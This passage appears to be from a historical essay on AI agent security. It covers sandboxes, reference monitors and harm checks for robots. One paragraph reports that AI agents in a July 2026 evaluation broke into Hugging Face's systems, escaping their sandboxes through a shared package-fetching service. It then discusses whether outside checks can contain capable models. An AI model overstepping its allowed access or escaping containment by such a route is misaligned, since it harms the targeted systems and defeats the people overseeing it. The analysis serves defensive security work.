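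The other rival explanation is convenience, since sandboxes already existed, but that can't account for the timing. Hempel and colleagues did assemble Kairos largely from available parts: a manager for small virtual machines, a Linux file system that keeps changes in a separate layer, and an ordinary web proxy. Unix accounts predate the softbots, though, and Goldberg and colleagues built Janus in the same years, yet the softbot papers describe no sandbox. The softbot was a research prototype that rarely ran for more than a few days without a restart, and documents it read couldn't give it new goals. Coding agents have many users, valuable permissions and inputs that strangers can write. Those conditions created the demand for sandboxes, and the existing tools made it easy to meet.

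### Harm checks that stayed inside

The move from planner to gate was never complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for enforcing policy outside the model, calls model robustness the dominant approach among researchers. Developers still train models to refuse harmful requests, which puts a harm check inside the component that chooses the actions.

Robotics continued Weld and Etzioni's approach most directly. *AutoRT* (2024) uses a model to propose tasks for robots and gives it rules adapted from Asimov, along with practical ones, such as not lifting anything heavier than a book. It drops the clause about harm through inaction, which had also troubled Weld and Etzioni, because its developers didn't want to bias the robot. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) instructs a model to work out a safe version of the user's goal, to report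 that none exists if it can't, and to find another safe route when the direct one would break a rule. These instructions closely resemble the planner's evasion and refusal, but they depend on a model's judgment instead of a formal test.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a design between a planner and a gate. A simulator predicts the outcome of each task the robot might do, and a "governor" ranks the tasks by Asimov's laws, preferring those that keep a person further from danger. The governor is separate from the simulator and the proposed tasks, but it can compare alternatives as a planner does. It depends on the simulator's predictions as heavily as the softbot depended on its command descriptions.

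Judgments about intent have also reappeared outside the agent. Hempel and colleagues let a model or a person decide on actions that their rules leave open, because users can rarely specify everything they want in advance.

### What the 1972 reasoning explains

Anderson's requirements had the clearest influence where they ruled out a design. Hempel and colleagues start with an agent that may run any code and conclude from the requirements that the monitor must be out of the agent's reach, so Kairos sits at the edge of a virtual machine.

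The reasoning also predicts failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation with some of the models' safeguards switched off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents ran in separate sandboxes but exchanged messages and reached the Internet through a shared service for fetching software packages. The sandbox blocked direct connections, but the service made requests on the agents' behalf. The supervisor in GCOS III had the same flaw in 1972. No outside attacker directed the agents, so the hostility came from the untrusted component itself rather than from a user, as Anderson had expected.

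Some people conclude from such incidents that no outside check will contain a sufficiently capable model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the protections failed because they didn't apply the principles fully. That explanation is fair for the package service, but it could be given for almost any escape, since someone can always describe the route afterward as an unchecked path. The verifiability requirement makes the explanation less empty, because it requires evidence, before any failure, that no such path exists. Nobody had that evidence for a large, general-purpose package service, and the paper concedes that such services are hard to validate.

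The 1972 argument does not explain why planners disappeared, and it applies to the first agents that ran commands only as a later criticism. The builders of many later gates could have reached the design by another route and added the argument afterward as a justification. It can still be a good reason to keep a gate, even if it is not why the gate was built.

This reasoning helps least with the rule about the tape. The Air Force's monitor took its policy from existing secrecy rules, but Adams's gate has only a sentence about disk space, which somebody must turn into rules that cover his unwritten wish to keep his paper. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the ideal is that the sentence and the formal policy allow and forbid the same actions in every situation the agent can reach. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so any automatic check of this match can be wrong. The paper lists translating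 the sentence into a policy as an open research problem. This problem is close to the question Weld and Etzioni asked in 1994 about how to formalize harm.
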